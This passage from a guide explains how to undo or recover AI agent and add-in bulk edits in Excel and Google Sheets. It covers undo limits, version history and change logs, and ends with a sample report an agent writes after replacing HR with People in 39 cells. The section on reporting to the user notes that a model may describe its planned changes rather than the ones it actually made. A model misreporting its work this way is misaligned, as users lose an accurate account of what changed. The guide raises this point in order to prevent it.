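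| Advanced Find and Replace, an add-on for Google Sheets | No |

VBA's Undo command can't reverse a macro's changes. Microsoft's *Application.Undo method (Excel)* explains that it reverses only the user's last action before the macro started. Excel also clears its Undo list whenever VBA code touches a worksheet, according to Rubberduck VBA, so the user can't undo their own earlier work either. For Office Scripts, Microsoft tells users to restore an earlier version of the workbook instead.

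Add-ins used to clear the Undo list too. *Excel announces undo support for 3rd-party web add-ins* (Wu, 2025) reports that users can now undo most add-in edits with Ctrl+Z. By default, each undo step covers one context.sync() call, which sends a batch of the add-in's changes to Excel. If an add-in changed the 39 cells in three batches, ending with Codes, pressing Ctrl+Z once would restore only the key in Codes. The employees' department would still be People, so their cost-centre lookups would fail until the user pressed Ctrl+Z again.

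Developers can avoid this by grouping the batches into a single step. A group has a time limit of 20 seconds by default and 120 at most, so a very long edit may still need several steps.

Some add-in commands still clear the Undo list, and Microsoft warns that users can't undo anything from before such a command. Saving the workbook clears the list on every platform, and renaming, hiding or unhiding a sheet clears it on Windows and Mac. If an agent replaces the text and then renames the budget tab, the user can no longer undo the replacement. An agent that has to do both should rename the tab first and leave saving to the user or AutoSave. Excel for Windows or Mac returns an error if the agent puts the renaming in the same undo group as the replacement.

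Anthropic tells users of Claude for Excel that they can undo its changes with Excel's standard undo function. The add-in can also record its actions on a sheet named Claude Log, but it is unclear from Anthropic's description whether the log includes the cells' old contents. Anthropic now also recommends starting with a trusted copy of the workbook before asking Claude to make widespread edits. This is safer because recovery then doesn't depend on which commands the add-in used.

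### Version history and change records in Excel

Version history can restore a workbook after any of these edits if it includes a version from before the edit. In Excel, the user opens File > Info > Version History, selects that version and clicks Restore. According to Microsoft, this works only for files in OneDrive or SharePoint, so a workbook on a local drive needs a backup copy made beforehand.

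A version can't include unsaved work. Since July 2026, Copilot can edit workbooks with AutoSave turned off. According to Microsoft's announcement in Releasebot's *Excel Updates & Release Notes* (2026), if there are unsaved changes, Excel suggests turning AutoSave on before Copilot starts, but the user can decline. Saving before Copilot starts gives the user a version to return to.

Excel's Show Changes pane can help with the address check. It lists who changed which cells, when, and what they contained before, for up to 365 days. For a bulk edit, Microsoft's *Show changes made in a workbook* tells users to open its card to view the individual changes. An update for early testers in November 2026 also groups Copilot's edits into summary cards, which the user still has to open to find a changed employee number.

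The pane isn't a reliable log for restoring cells. Microsoft's *Get help with Show Changes in Excel* lists several gaps:

- Previous values may be missing if VBA or an add-in made the change.
- The pane doesn't record formatting, filtering or the hiding of cells.
- Uploading or replacing the file can empty the pane.

The last gap is that the pane may show no record of the replacement when an agent edits a downloaded file with a script and uploads the result.

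In *What's New in Excel (August 2026)*, published on August 25, Microsoft announced a change history skill for Copilot that can summarize recent edits and identify the people or AI tools that made them. According to the text on Releasebot, the skill can also help undo specific edits or restore formulas by returning the workbook to an earlier working state.

Microsoft's help page *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel* describes a more limited use, which is asking about past changes with questions such as "What changes has Copilot made to this workbook?" To restore multiple changes, it sends users to Version History. Copilot also reports only changes that Excel has tracked, so it misses the same changes as the Show Changes pane. A saved version is the better safeguard for a replacement in 39 cells.

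### Undo and version history in Google Sheets

After Gemini completes a single action such as find and replace, it shows an Undo button. Google says the button is available only until the user makes further changes, so the user has to check the result before doing any other work.

Changes made by add-ons can be harder to undo. Ablebits' *How to find and replace data in Google Sheets* warns that Google Sheets can't undo changes made by its Advanced Find and Replace add-on. The risk is greater because the add-on can search every sheet, including hidden ones. Ablebits advises users to duplicate the sheets first or be ready to restore an earlier version.

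Copying the whole file is safer than duplicating sheets inside it. If a duplicate of the Staff sheet were in the same file, a replacement across all sheets would change the duplicate too.

Google's *Find what's changed in a file* explains how to restore an earlier version, but restoring one clears the cell-by-cell edit history from before the restore. Making a copy of the earlier version instead keeps that history. An agent can then take the old contents of the damaged cells from the copy without discarding later work.

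Google may merge versions, so the version from just before the edit might not be kept separately. Naming that version prevents the merge, and a spreadsheet can have up to 15 named versions. Only people who can edit the file can see its version history.

Right-clicking a cell and choosing "Show edit history" shows who changed it, but not changes that formulas caused. So if the agent misses the key in Codes and a cost-centre cell fails, that cell's history won't explain the error. The page doesn't cover how version history treats Apps Script edits, so developers should test that on a copy before relying on it.

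### The report to the user

A user who wasn't watching the edit needs to know what changed and how to reverse it. OpenAI suggests including a request for a summary of changes in the prompt to ChatGPT. The numbers in that summary should come from comparing the original and edited files, because without that comparison the model may report the planned changes rather than the actual ones.

If a check fails, the agent should repair the edit and run all six checks again before reporting. If it can't repair something, that belongs at the top of the report. After a correct edit of the example workbook, the agent could write:

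```text
I changed HR to People in 39 cells on 3 sheets, as planned.

Changed
  Staff, Department column                          34
  Summary, formulas that count or add up HR staff    4
  Codes (hidden sheet), key for the cost centre      1

Left alone
  34 employee numbers such as HR-2041, because other
    files may use them to look people up
  6 formulas that refer to the HR tab, because the tab
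    keeps its name
  21 names and notes where "hr" is part of a word, such
    as Chris or three

There are no new errors or zeros. Headcounts, totals and cost centres are unchanged. I couldn't check whether other files look up "HR" in this workbook. Any that do will need the new name.

To reverse this
  Ask me to restore the 39 cells from the log. This keeps
  any later work in other cells.
  Or open "Staff workbook before HR edit.xlsx", which has
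  everything as it was, without later work.
  Please don't replace People with HR. That would also
  change 5 notes that already contained "people".
```
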